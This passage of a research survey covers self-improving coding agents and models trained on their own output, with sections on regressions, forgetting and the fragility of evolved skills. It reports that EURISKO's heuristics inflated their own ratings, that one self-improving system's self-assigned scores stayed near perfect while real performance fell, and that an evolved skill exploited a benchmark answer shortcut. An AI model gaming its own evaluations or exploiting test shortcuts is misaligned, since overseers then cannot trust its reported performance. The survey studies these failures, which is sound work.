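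The edits also did not seem to help more with the failures that prompted them than with other failures. In 12 of 145 edits (8.3%) across six DGM runs, the child solved the task that o1 had read about. Children solved 11.6% of their parents' other failures, a difference that chance could explain. The setup may explain why the edits weren't more targeted, since o1 was told to propose general improvements and the agent that implemented them never saw the failure. Three different failures led to the same proposal, a tool for changing a range of lines.

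The share of edits that produced a working agent rose from 43% in the first half of the SWE-bench run to 55% in the second. It should have fallen if damage to the editing tools had built up, so the run shows no sign of that problem. When the original agent made every edit, the share fell from 42% to 23%, perhaps because the code it was editing had become less and less like its own. The archive includes only agents that can edit code, which probably helps to keep the tools working.

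### Repairing one answer and breaking four

Rong He also ran two controlled studies in which small open models revised their own methods. In the first, Qwen3-4B answered 180 reasoning questions using a short playbook. Then, given one of its failures and the correct answer, it rewrote the playbook.

The clean playbook told the model to think briefly, finish with a line starting "Answer:", and use letters for multiple-choice questions. A second playbook added three wrong rules, one of which was to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. The rewrites had opposite effects on the two:

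| Starting playbook | Failures repaired | Correct answers broken | Average change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 28% of 37 | 31% of 143 | −19.0 points |
| With wrong rules | 25% of 84 | 11% of 96 | +5.4 points |

On the clean playbook, the feedback worked as intended. Rewrites fixed 52% of the failures shown to the model, compared with 27% of its other failures. But the average rewrite corrected about 10 wrong answers and made about 44 correct answers wrong.

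More than half of the broken answers ran out of space or ignored the required format. The clean playbook had no wrong rule to remove, so the model usually rewrote all of it, including the line that controlled length and format. Rewrites that kept this line lost 4.9 points on average, and the others lost 26.0. More space and more lenient grading cut the overall loss by about half. When the playbook contained wrong rules, the model mostly changed only the rule it suspected.

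### Are smaller edits safer?

The first study seems to suggest that an agent should change as little as possible. In the second, Rong He tested this on held-out questions with Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. He divided the playbook into seven modules and put the format instructions where the models could not edit them. After seeing a failure, each model rewrote either the whole playbook or only the module for one category of question.

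A third agent answered questions about a shop's database by writing short Python programs with a library of helper functions. When it edited only one module, it usually chose the helper function that the experimenter had identified in advance as the cause of the failure.

The next table compares one-module edits with whole rewrites, in percentage points. The accuracy figures are for edits made after the model saw the target failure itself.

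| | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini | Database agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct held-out answers broken | 0.6 fewer | 2.4 more | 4.5 more |
| Held-out accuracy | 0.5 higher | 2.5 lower | 6.8 higher |

Smaller edits were slightly safer for Qwen3-4B and less safe for the other two agents. The differences for the two playbook models are hard to interpret, because changing only the blank space in the playbook shifted Qwen3-4B's accuracy by up to 1.7 points and Phi-4-mini's by up to 4.2.

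A low breakage rate can mean that the editor changed very little. Whole rewrites of the database agent broke only 0.3% of correct answers, but 186 of the 357 working rewrites reproduced the old agent exactly, so they could neither break nor repair anything. One-module edits broke about 5% of correct answers but raised accuracy by 11.2 points, compared with 4.4 for whole rewrites.

The location of an edit seems to matter more than how much text the agent may change. In one condition, Qwen3-4B was shown a failure unrelated to the wrong rounding rule. It repaired 65% of the held-out errors caused by the rule when it could edit only the arithmetic module, which contained the rule, but 8% when it could rewrite everything. In practice, an agent would have to find the right module itself. Qwen3-4B was fairly good at this, and choosing its own module and then screening the results on separate questions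 gained 2.5 points over whole rewrites. Phi-4-mini showed no reliable gain.

The value of the feedback also depended on the agent. Qwen3-4B repaired a target failure 20 percentage points more often after seeing that failure than after seeing another from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, the advantage was 7 percentage points and could be due to chance. The database agent showed no advantage, because similar failures usually had the same cause and either one revealed it.

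None of this mattered much over several rounds. Starting from the playbook with the wrong rule, Qwen3-4B gained 14.5 points in eight steps with whole rewrites and 13.3 with smaller edits, in both cases by removing the rule. Starting from the clean playbook, it gained less than a point with either method. The tests used small models and artificial faults, so the exact rates may not carry over to large coding agents, but the results are enough to reject the general claim that smaller edits are safer.

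### Judging a version by its descendants

SICA and the DGM both assume that a version with a high score will make a good parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this. They call a version and all its descendants a clade, and they want to know how good the best agent in the clade will eventually be. Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), estimates this potential by pooling test results:

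estimated potential = tests passed by the whole clade / tests attempted by the whole clade

Say version A passes 30 of 60 tests, and its two children pass 15 and 18. Its clade has passed 63 of 180, or 35%. Version B passes only 24 of 60, but its children pass 30 and 33, so its clade has passed 87 of 180, or 48%. A system that goes by individual scores favors A as the next parent, while the HGM favors B. The HGM adds some randomness to the choice, so versions with few test results can still be chosen.

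After the searches, Wang and colleagues calculated how well each system's measure predicted the best score among a version's descendants. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction and 0 would be no relation:

| Measure | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SICA's | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| DGM's | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| HGM's pooled estimate | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The correlations leave the branch with the best descendant out of the HGM's estimate, because including it would give the HGM the answer. They also give more weight to versions with more test results. Without that weighting, the HGM's correlation on SWE-bench is only slightly higher than the others, at 0.51 compared with 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the DGM. The estimate also offers no advantage for a new version, which has no descendants yet.

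All three systems started from an agent that solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. After 800 test runs, the HGM's best agent solved 56.7% (34 tasks), the DGM's 53.3% (32) and SICA's 50.0% (30). These differences are small enough that the ranking could be luck. A larger HGM search produced more convincing results, raising the score on the full set of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 53.2% to 61.4%. The same agent also improved from 34.8% to 40.1% on tasks the search had not used.

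SICA also got stuck during its run on SWE-bench. After 360 test runs, its attempts to edit itself repeatedly sent the model more text than it could accept, and SICA made no further changes. Wang and colleagues do not say whether an earlier edit caused this. But a system that always picks its best version can get stuck this way, because it will keep picking that version even if the version can no longer complete an edit.

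HGM's results imply that rejecting every child that loses a task, the obvious remedy for regressions, would discard some children that would have had better descendants. A developer can avoid this by keeping such children in the archive as possible parents without releasing them to users.

### Agents that edit their improvement procedure

In the DGM, people wrote the prompts that o1 follows when diagnosing a failure, and the agent cannot change them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself.

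Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They ran each system five times, for 100 rounds per run. The median held-out scores were:

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First version | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent cannot change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
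| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The first version scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. The archive was again important.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the improved meta agents on a new problem, improving an untrained task agent that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics questions. In 50 rounds, the improved meta agents raised the task agent's score from 0 to a median of 0.620, while the original meta agent did not raise it at all. Better ways of editing can therefore carry over from one domain to another, and harmful ones presumably can too.

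One hyperagent wrote itself a memory of earlier versions, which shows how an average can hide a severe regression. Version 55 classified 63% of papers correctly and version 64 classified 61%, but version 55 recognised 88% of the rejected papers and version 64 only 58%. At least 30% of the rejected papers must have gone from right to wrong, and gains on accepted papers offset nearly all of that loss in the overall accuracy.

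The memory also records a regression that the hyperagent noticed. Version 66 fell to 52% because a change meant to make the reviewer less harsh led it to accept 94% of papers. The hyperagent identified the overcorrection and rewrote the prompt with explicit grounds for rejection. It had also written a performance tracker, but this stored only one overall score per version and domain, so it could reveal a collapse like this one but not a change that made the agent fail some tasks and solve an equal number of new ones.

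In the main experiments, hyperagents could not modify the benchmark or the rule for choosing parents. EURISKO's heuristics could inflate their own ratings until Lenat's team protected part of the code, which is a good reason to keep the scoring out of an agent's reach. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in self-improvement experiments, where the scores a system gave itself stayed near perfect while its real performance stayed low or got worse.

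*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) extended hyperagents with a model that predicts each task's result before the benchmark runs. If the predicted average is lower than the parent's score, the meta agent sees the task-by-task predictions and gets one chance to revise the edit. The predictions distinguish wrong answers from missing ones, which need different repairs but count as the same failure in a pass rate. On 166 held-out coding tasks, the median gain was 13.25 points, compared with 5.42 for ordinary hyperagents. Xie and colleagues measured average scores, so it is unclear whether the predictions prevented regressions or mainly led to more repairs.

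Other recent systems search without benchmark scores. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes inspecting the code of different versions and combining compatible changes. In *SelfSearch* (2026), an agent revises itself using records of its earlier self-editing, and the resulting agent solved 5 percentage points more of the tasks in a multilingual version of SWE-bench. Searching without scores avoids selecting versions that scored well by luck and removes the need to test every new version, but a system that never reruns old tasks during its search can't directly detect when it has lost the ability to solve one.

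## How training on its own output makes a model lose earlier skills

Some agents edit their prompts, skills or code and leave the language model inside them unchanged. Other systems retrain the model on examples it wrote, which changes its weights. A developer can remove a bad skill by deleting its file, but once a model has learned from a bad training example, the developer has to restore weights saved before the update or train again.

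### Keeping the solutions that reach the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, described an early version of this loop. They started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, and a set of questions with known answers but no worked solutions:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the right answer as a hint and writes new reasoning.
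3. A program keeps only the solutions that end in the right answer, and removes the hints.
4. The researchers train the original GPT-J on these solutions.
5. The newly trained model starts again at step 1.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%.

Step 3 checks the answer but not the reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a guess is right 20% of the time. Suppose the model reasons soundly on 500 of 1,000 questions and guesses on the rest. Even without hints, the program keeps 500 sound solutions and about 100 flawed ones, so one training example in six teaches a bad method. With yes-or-no questions, one in three examples would be flawed.

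In one CommonsenseQA question, a man drinks coffee while he waits for his wife to arrive from France, and the official answer is that he is at a train station. A model that had learned to use hints generated a solution that passes the filter, but the solution states that people wait for flights at airports and that the answer is therefore the train station.

Filtering by final answer works better for arithmetic, where a wrong step almost always gives a wrong result. But when Zelikman and colleagues made the sampling more random to get more solutions, more of them reached correct answers through bad reasoning. The model's written arithmetic gradually became nonsensical, and the model stopped improving.

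Because STaR retrains the original GPT-J in every round, damage to the weights does not build up directly. A bad method can still carry over, since the previous round's model generates the training examples. The experiments measured only the skills STaR was training, so they don't show which unrelated skills the model lost. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that STaR commonly makes the model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

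### Why one update affects many tasks

A model uses the same weights for many tasks. The gradient of a task's error lists how fast that error rises as each weight increases, and training on the task moves the weights the opposite way. For a small step of size η on a new task, the error on an old task changes by about

change in old-task error ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

where g_old and g_new are the two gradients. The old error rises if their product is negative, which means that the two tasks on balance pull the weights in opposite directions.

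In a model with two weights, where g_new = (2, −1), g_old = (1, 3) and η = 0.1, the step lowers the first weight by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.1. The new task's error falls by 0.5, but the old task's error rises by 0.1. The change to the first weight helps both tasks, while the change to the second harms only the old one. Training only the first weight would lower the new error by 0.4 and the old error by 0.2.

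If the old task's error is already at its minimum, g_old is zero, and the damage depends on curvature instead, as in the formula from *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*

### Self-Adapting Language Models

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues introduce SEAL, a system in which the model writes its own training data and, for some tasks, chooses the training settings. They call this output a self-edit. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines the term more broadly, as an executable procedure by which a system is meant to change itself so that its next version does better.

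In SEAL's main experiment, researchers taught facts to Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. The model read a short encyclopedia passage and listed its implications. The researchers trained the model on that text, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the passage again.

An outer loop taught the model to write more useful self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five self-edits, and the researchers tried each one in three separate training runs. They then trained the model to write more like the best self-edit for each passage. One round took 750 small training runs and about six hours on two high-end processors, and they did two rounds. The table gives the accuracy on new passages, in percent:

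| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and implications, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to vary the examples of a visual puzzle, how large to make the training steps and how often to repeat them. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its self-edits led to the right answer, up from 20% before it. The test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because this kind of training could solve them.

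In the one-passage tests, each update started from the same model, so the effects of updates could not accumulate. Zweiger and colleagues therefore also trained the model on eight passages in sequence, keeping each update and retesting the model on all earlier passages after each one. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse. The standard errors were about 2 to 4 percentage points, so small changes between consecutive updates mean little. The reward in SEAL's outer loop counted only the current passage, so it did not discourage self-edits that damaged older knowledge.

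### A hundred updates in a row

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, ran a longer test with 100 passages. They compared SEAL's procedure with their own system, SCoL, in which the model chooses up to 10 of its 28 layers for each update. SCoL trains the model to make this choice, using the reward

reward = accuracy on the current passage − λ × average drop on earlier passages

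With λ = 1, an update that reaches 60% on the new passage but costs the earlier ones 15 points on average gets a reward of 45 points. One that reaches 50% and costs 2 points gets 48, so SCoL prefers it. The results, in percent, were:

| Method | Accuracy just after each passage | Accuracy on earlier passages after all 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| SEAL's procedure | 13.7 | 1.3 |
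| SCoL, λ = 0 | 34.3 | 14.6 |
| SCoL, λ = 1 | 35.4 | 20.5 |
| Always the last 10 layers | 28.8 | 20.1 |

After SEAL's procedure, the model could answer almost none of the questions, though it had originally answered more than a quarter of them. Bad training text can't explain this, because a frozen copy of a SEAL model had written all the implications in advance. Training on the same material in a single batch gave a score of 26.5%, so the damage came mainly from making the updates one after another. This test used a different model variant and different training settings from SEAL's eight-passage experiment, so the two together don't show at what point a gradual decline becomes a collapse.

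Penalising forgetting raised final accuracy from 14.6% to 20.5%, but always updating the last 10 layers did almost as well. The learned choice of layers mainly helped the model absorb new passages. Even with SCoL, accuracy on these passages after 100 updates was below the 28.2% the model scored before any updates.

SCoL also takes a lot of compute to train. It tried ten candidate updates for each of 50 passages in each of two rounds, 1,000 in all, and checked each one against the earlier passages. *STABLE* (2025) instead keeps SEAL's way of writing self-edits and adds a test to reject or scale down updates that do too much damage.

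### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics, science questions or tool use to compare how much the two methods make a model forget. Among copies that had learned the new task equally well, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised training lowered them substantially.

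They found that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers to the new task move away from its original ones. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one question is

KL = Σ p_old(y) × ln(p_old(y) / p_new(y))

summed over the possible answers y. Suppose a question has two equally good answers and the original model gives each half the time. A new model that splits them 60 to 40 has a divergence of 0.02, while one that splits them 90 to 10 has a divergence of 0.51, though both are always right. Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original because it strengthens answers the model already gives. Supervised training pulls the model towards whichever answers the data contains.

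The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. The image experiment also provides evidence that the divergence causes forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels that required the smallest divergence, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less but learns more slowly than supervised training, in a test on science questions with a model of the same size. It reports that the divergence alone does not fully predict forgetting, and that supervised training disrupted more of the model's internal circuits. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reviews recent comparisons and concludes that the outcome depends on the training objective and on whether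 the target answers include old behaviour, so knowing only whether training is supervised or reinforcement is not enough to predict how much a model will forget.

These results suggest that STaR should cause less forgetting than training on human-written solutions, since it mostly reinforces solutions the model can already produce. The model also writes SEAL's self-edits, but it does so with the passage in its context. Without the passage, it would have assigned many of those statements a low probability, so learning them probably requires a larger change to the model.

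### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes examples of old tasks into the new training data, so each training step also covers the old tasks. Developers often lack the original data, but a saved copy of the model can generate a substitute. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. The model completely lost the ability to do earlier tasks without replay, but lost none of it when the training data included examples generated by its previous version.

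They also trained a 1-billion-weight Llama model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Penalising changes in its predictions on self-generated text almost eliminated the losses on three general-knowledge benchmarks. Training it to reproduce text from another model's training data made forgetting worse, perhaps because it also had to learn that unfamiliar text.

Replay needs spare capacity. When Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to a small model already trained on 17,000 tokens of text per weight, it lost some of its English whenever its Spanish improved. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without that loss. Most of their models had under 50 million weights, so the point at which a large model runs out of spare capacity is uncertain.

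Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, measured the price of replay when the total number of training examples is fixed. They trained a 4-billion-weight model on 256 examples of medical questions, then replaced 59 of them with replay:

| Training examples | Gain on medical questions (points) | Worst loss on a held-out task (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 medical | 1.17 | 1.56 |
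| 197 medical, 59 stored old examples | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 197 medical, 59 with answers by the old model | 0.49 | 0.68 |

Self-generated answers gave slightly more protection than stored ones but reduced the gain by more than half. Each row averages only two training runs, so the ranking of the two kinds of replay is tentative.

Replay can interfere much less with new learning if the old examples are added to the new ones rather than replacing some of them, though training then takes more computing time. In another experiment, on classifying opinions in texts, every method gained about 28 points on the new task. Training without replay lowered accuracy on four held-out tasks by 4.3 points on average, and replaying one old task barely helped. Replaying four old tasks raised held-out accuracy by about a point.

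Some regressions remain even with broad replay. After training on 1,024 medical questions with self-generated replay of four tasks, the 4-billion-weight model failed 4.0% of the held-out questions it had previously answered correctly, and a 0.6-billion-weight model failed 11.3%. In two runs without replay, the larger model went from right to wrong on an average of 3.56% of held-out questions and from wrong to right on 3.61%, so its accuracy barely changed.

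### Limiting the change in weights

The simplest way to limit change is to take smaller training steps. Cho and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-weight model on the opinion task with five step sizes and the same number of steps:

| Step size, relative to the smallest | Gain on the new task (points) | Correct held-out answers kept | Worst loss on a held-out task (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
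| 1 | 12.0 | 97.0% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 94.7% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 89.6% | 9.6 |
| 30 | 9.7 | 82.2% | 19.6 |
| 100 | −2.1 | 32.9% | 63.2 |

Larger steps consistently broke more old answers. The effect on learning is less clear, since the gain of 3.3 points has a standard error of 5.1. The smallest steps also gave the largest gain here, but small steps usually make training slower. Marek and colleagues found that at low step sizes, a model needs about ten times as many steps if each is a tenth as large. Adding replay let them use large steps without much forgetting.

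Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its estimated importance for old tasks. In the two-weight example, it would mainly limit changes to the second weight. Wang and colleagues note that estimating importance reliably takes a lot of computation for large language models. Limiting the total change in weights takes less computation but is less precise, because the size of that change did not consistently predict forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

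### Training separate add-on modules

A developer can also freeze the original weights and train a small module that adds its output to theirs. The most common kind is LoRA, which represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two narrow tables. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, a LoRA module of width 8 has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

Training only small added modules does not by itself prevent forgetting. SEAL and SCoL both train such modules with LoRA, and SEAL's procedure still collapsed over 100 passages. When Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-weight model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than ordinary training and forgot more. They used the same low step size for every method, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage.

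The main advantage of a module is that a developer can remove it. If it stays separate, switching it off restores the original model exactly. SCoL loses this advantage because it merges each module into the weights before training the next. Keeping a separate module for every update preserves the advantage, but an old skill can still fail if the system chooses the wrong module for a task.

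## Whether self-generated systems are more fragile than hand-built ones

Self-generated skills, harnesses and model updates can all break tasks that used to work. But people break working software too, so these failures alone don't show that self-generated systems are more fragile. The argument that they are has four premises:

1. Nobody recorded why a generated method works, so a later editor cannot tell which parts must stay.
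2. The method depends on other parts of the system in ways that nobody wrote down.
3. The system kept the method only because it passed the tests at hand, so it may fail on anything the tests left out.
4. Later methods build on it and inherit its faults.

If all four hold more strongly for generated methods than for human-written ones, a small change should break more in a self-generated system.

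"Fragile" can mean three different things here. Generated methods might perform worse than human-written ones, generalise worse to new tasks, or be more brittle, meaning that each change to them causes more regressions.

### How far the argument applies to human-written methods

The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used XCON, a set of hand-written rules, to configure computer systems. XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, for XCON's successor.

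Part of the trouble with large rule bases is that people usually don't specify clearly what each rule is for. Yen, Juang and MacGregor point out in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that this makes rules hard to understand and modify. Missing reasons are therefore a problem in hand-built systems too, though CAIA's uncommented C code is an extreme case. XCON's large rule base was not easy to maintain even though people wrote it, but its history doesn't include a regression rate for comparison.

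DEC could ask a rule's author what the rule was for, as long as that person still worked there. A self-revising agent can instead log the failure that prompted each edit and the score that followed. The log shows why the new text was added, but not how other tasks depended on the text it replaced.

Hidden dependencies are just as familiar in systems that people design. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues at Google described machine-learning products in which "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a spam filter judges messages by sender and wording. If a developer removes the sender information and retrains the filter, it has to rely more on wording and may start to block a newsletter it used to let through. People designed such products, but training set the weights inside them, so the example shows that careful engineering around a learned component does not prevent hidden dependencies.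 It is weaker evidence about systems in which people wrote every method.

Purely human-written instructions can also have hidden dependencies. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on nine benchmarks with four models and four increasingly elaborate harnesses. One skill, for the reading test SQuAD, was an 18-word human-written sentence that told the model to answer with the shortest suitable piece of the text. With a minimal harness, it raised the score of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 10.7% to 76.9%. With a harness that prescribed its own answer format, the model scored only 55.0% using the same skill. With a harness that also reported errors and allowed retries, it scored 80.8% with the skill, but 78.6% without any skill.

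Programmers also accept code because it passes the tests, though a reviewer can reject a passing change that looks too specific. Piao and colleagues tested a language model as this kind of reviewer. Its ratings of finished skills agreed with the skills' scores on held-out tasks in 108 of 126 pairs. It was much worse at predicting the effects of single edits, with a correlation of 0.39 on spreadsheet tasks and about zero on biomedical ones. Nobody showed the same edits to human reviewers, so it is unclear whether people would do better.

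Nearly all software builds on earlier code, but a self-generating system can partly avoid doing so. Piao and colleagues' method, GSO, stores only a guide on how to write skills. It writes a new skill for every task and then discards it, so a bad skill can't harm the next task, although a bad edit to the guide can. GSO scored highest on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points, but it had a retry that the other methods lacked.

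The premises describe many human-written systems too, so they can't settle the question without measurements of both kinds.

### Evolved skills against a few human-written lines

Jin and colleagues made the most direct comparison of performance. They used Trace2Skill, a method that turns lessons from an agent's successes and failures into a skill. It starts from a few human-written lines, between 17 and 85 words on most benchmarks, and replaces them only if the new skill does better on a set of validation tasks. The researchers also ran the rejected skills on the test tasks. Qwen3.5-9B both wrote and used the skills, and on five of seven benchmarks the evolved skill did no better than the human-written lines:

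| Benchmark | Kind of task | Human-written lines (%) | Evolved skill (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCSB SOP | Following procedures | 62.0 | 49.2 |
| SQuAD | Answering from a supplied text | 73.0 | 67.0 |
| Amazon SOP | Following procedures | 50.5 | 45.4 |
| Hotpot Context | Combining facts from supplied texts | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| SimpleQA | Recalling facts | 6.8 | 6.3 |

Chance could explain the losses on Amazon SOP and SimpleQA, but those on UCSB SOP and SQuAD are too large for that. On SQuAD, the evolved skill did worse only when answers had to match exactly.

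The evolved skill scored higher than the human-written lines on the other two benchmarks. On Hotpot FullWiki, where the agent must find its own evidence, the margin was 11.6 points, even though the validation check had rejected the evolved skill.

Its win on LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, came partly from a shortcut. One answer option appeared in 53 of the 124 questions and was always correct, and the skill contained a rule for picking it. With the skill, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 71.5% on those questions but fell from 52.7% to 43.7% on the other 71. This regression doesn't show in overall accuracy, which rose from about 35% to 56%.

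A stronger model may write better skills. When GPT-5.6-Sol wrote them instead, the Trace2Skill skills beat the human-written lines by 5.4 points on UCSB SOP, but there was still no gain on SimpleQA.

The comparison also confounds authorship with length. The evolved LiveMath skill had 2,603 words, so the human-written lines may have done well because they were short and general. A long human-written skill might also hurt the model's performance, and a model told to write 50 words might do as well as a person. However, longer skills written by experts can be valuable, and in Guo and colleagues' experiments, models made such skills worse by rewriting them.

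### Whether evolved skills carry over to new tasks and models

Piao and colleagues measured how much of a skill's benefit carries over to unseen tasks of the same kind. They tested five self-evolving methods and one that writes a skill once, on six benchmarks, which gave 36 skills. For each one they calculated

retention = gain on held-out tasks − gain on training tasks

where both gains are relative to the agent without a skill. If a skill raises the training score from 40% to 60% and the held-out score from 30% to 35%, its retention is 5 − 20, or −15 points. Measuring each gain separately allows for held-out tasks that are harder to begin with.

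Of the 21 skills that improved performance on their training tasks, 5 kept the whole gain on held-out tasks, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. Retention ranged from −15.0 to +3.4 points. With 10 of all 36 skills, the agent scored lower on held-out tasks than it did without a skill.

These test sets had 17 to 40 tasks, so a single task could move a score by 2.5 to 5.9 points and change whether a skill counted as keeping "all" or "part" of its gain. Gains also normally shrink somewhat when a method keeps its best-scoring version, as in Hu and Tang's experiments.

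Piao and colleagues found that evolved skills often generalise poorly, but they included no human-written skills, so their results don't show that evolved skills generalise worse than human-written ones. A person who revised a skill after watching the same training failures might also write rules that were too specific.

Jin and colleagues tested a different kind of generalisation by giving skills to models that had not written them. One skill that the SkillOpt method had tuned for Qwen3.5-9B lowered the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol's score on Hotpot Context from 62.0% to 13.6%. A correct answer still appeared somewhere in 74.1% of GPT-5.6-Sol's responses, but the skill made it fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts. A developer who upgraded the model and kept the skill unchanged could therefore cause a severe regression.

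Here there is a human-written baseline. Jin and colleagues compared each skill with no skill across the four models and four harnesses, and counted the cases where the average score moved by at least 5 points:

| Skill | Comparisons | Better by 5 points or more | Worse by 5 points or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few human-written lines | 80 | 28 | 4 |
| Written by Qwen3.5-9B in one attempt | 96 | 15 | 12 |
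| Tuned by SkillOpt over many attempts | 96 | 14 | 21 |

The short human-written instructions did harm in 5% of comparisons, and SkillOpt's skills in 22%. This is good evidence that the human-written instructions transferred better than skills a small model had written for itself. The table somewhat favours the human-written instructions because it leaves out LiveMath, where Trace2Skill had replaced them with a better-scoring skill. It also measures the effect of adding a finished skill, not how many tasks break when someone edits one.

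### Agents that keep building on their own code

Studies of long software projects test whether problems build up as an agent extends its earlier work. The agents write this software for other people, so it is not strictly a self-generated method, but they do have to build on their own design decisions.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on 15 models on 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages. At each stage the requirements changed, and the agent had to extend its own program without seeing the tests. No agent completed a whole problem. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, passed all the new tests in 28.1% of stages. In nearly half of those stages it failed at least one older test, so it passed both the new and the old tests in only 14.8% of all stages. Some of those failures were probably not regressions, because the agent may never have passed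 the older test.

The researchers also compared the agents' code with 473 Python repositories, as a baseline for human work. In the agents' code, 68% of the complexity was in functions with more than ten independent paths, compared with 34% in the repositories. About 44% of the agents' lines were redundant or duplicated, compared with 19% in the repositories. Complexity became more concentrated over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the repositories. The pace of these changes is hard to compare because each agent stage adds a feature, while the repository snapshots came from randomly chosen commits.

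Untidy code does not necessarily break more often, either. When Orlanski and colleagues told the GPT-5.5 agent to avoid common kinds of clutter, the share of complexity in complicated functions fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages in which the agent passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Tidier code may still help in longer projects.

Newer models still often fail on long sequences of changes. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, tested nine models on 69 projects with 5 to 15 steps each, such as taking an interpreter from version 5.1 of the language Lua to version 5.5. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in 18.5% of its attempts. The rate is low partly because failures compound. An agent that passes each of eight steps 81% of the time, independently, completes all eight only about 18.5% of the time. Most steps retest old behaviour, but the overall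 figure doesn't separate regressions from new work that the agent never got right. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) reports that scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to 38% in continuous development, but these scores don't separate the two either.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counted regressions. It gave agents 100 tasks, each starting from a real Python codebase. The agents had up to 20 rounds to work towards a later version of the code, which the original developers had reached after 233 days on average. Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had previously passed. Only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided regressions in more than half.

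These rates are high, but the rules of the experiment made regressions more likely. One agent read the failing tests and wrote requirements, while a second agent changed the code and was not allowed to run any tests. Professional programmers rarely work that way. Chen and colleagues also didn't count how often the original developers broke tests over the same 233 days. And since each project began with human-written code, the results show how well agents maintain code, not how fragile agent-written code is.

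### Bug fixes after agent and human changes

The closest evidence on regressions per change comes from open-source projects where both people and agents submit pull requests, which are proposed changes that a maintainer can merge.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that repaired a fault in an earlier one. Of 2,012 merged agent changes, 3.68% needed such a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human changes. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). A language model identified most of the fixes, and a person who checked a sample of those confirmed about 90%.

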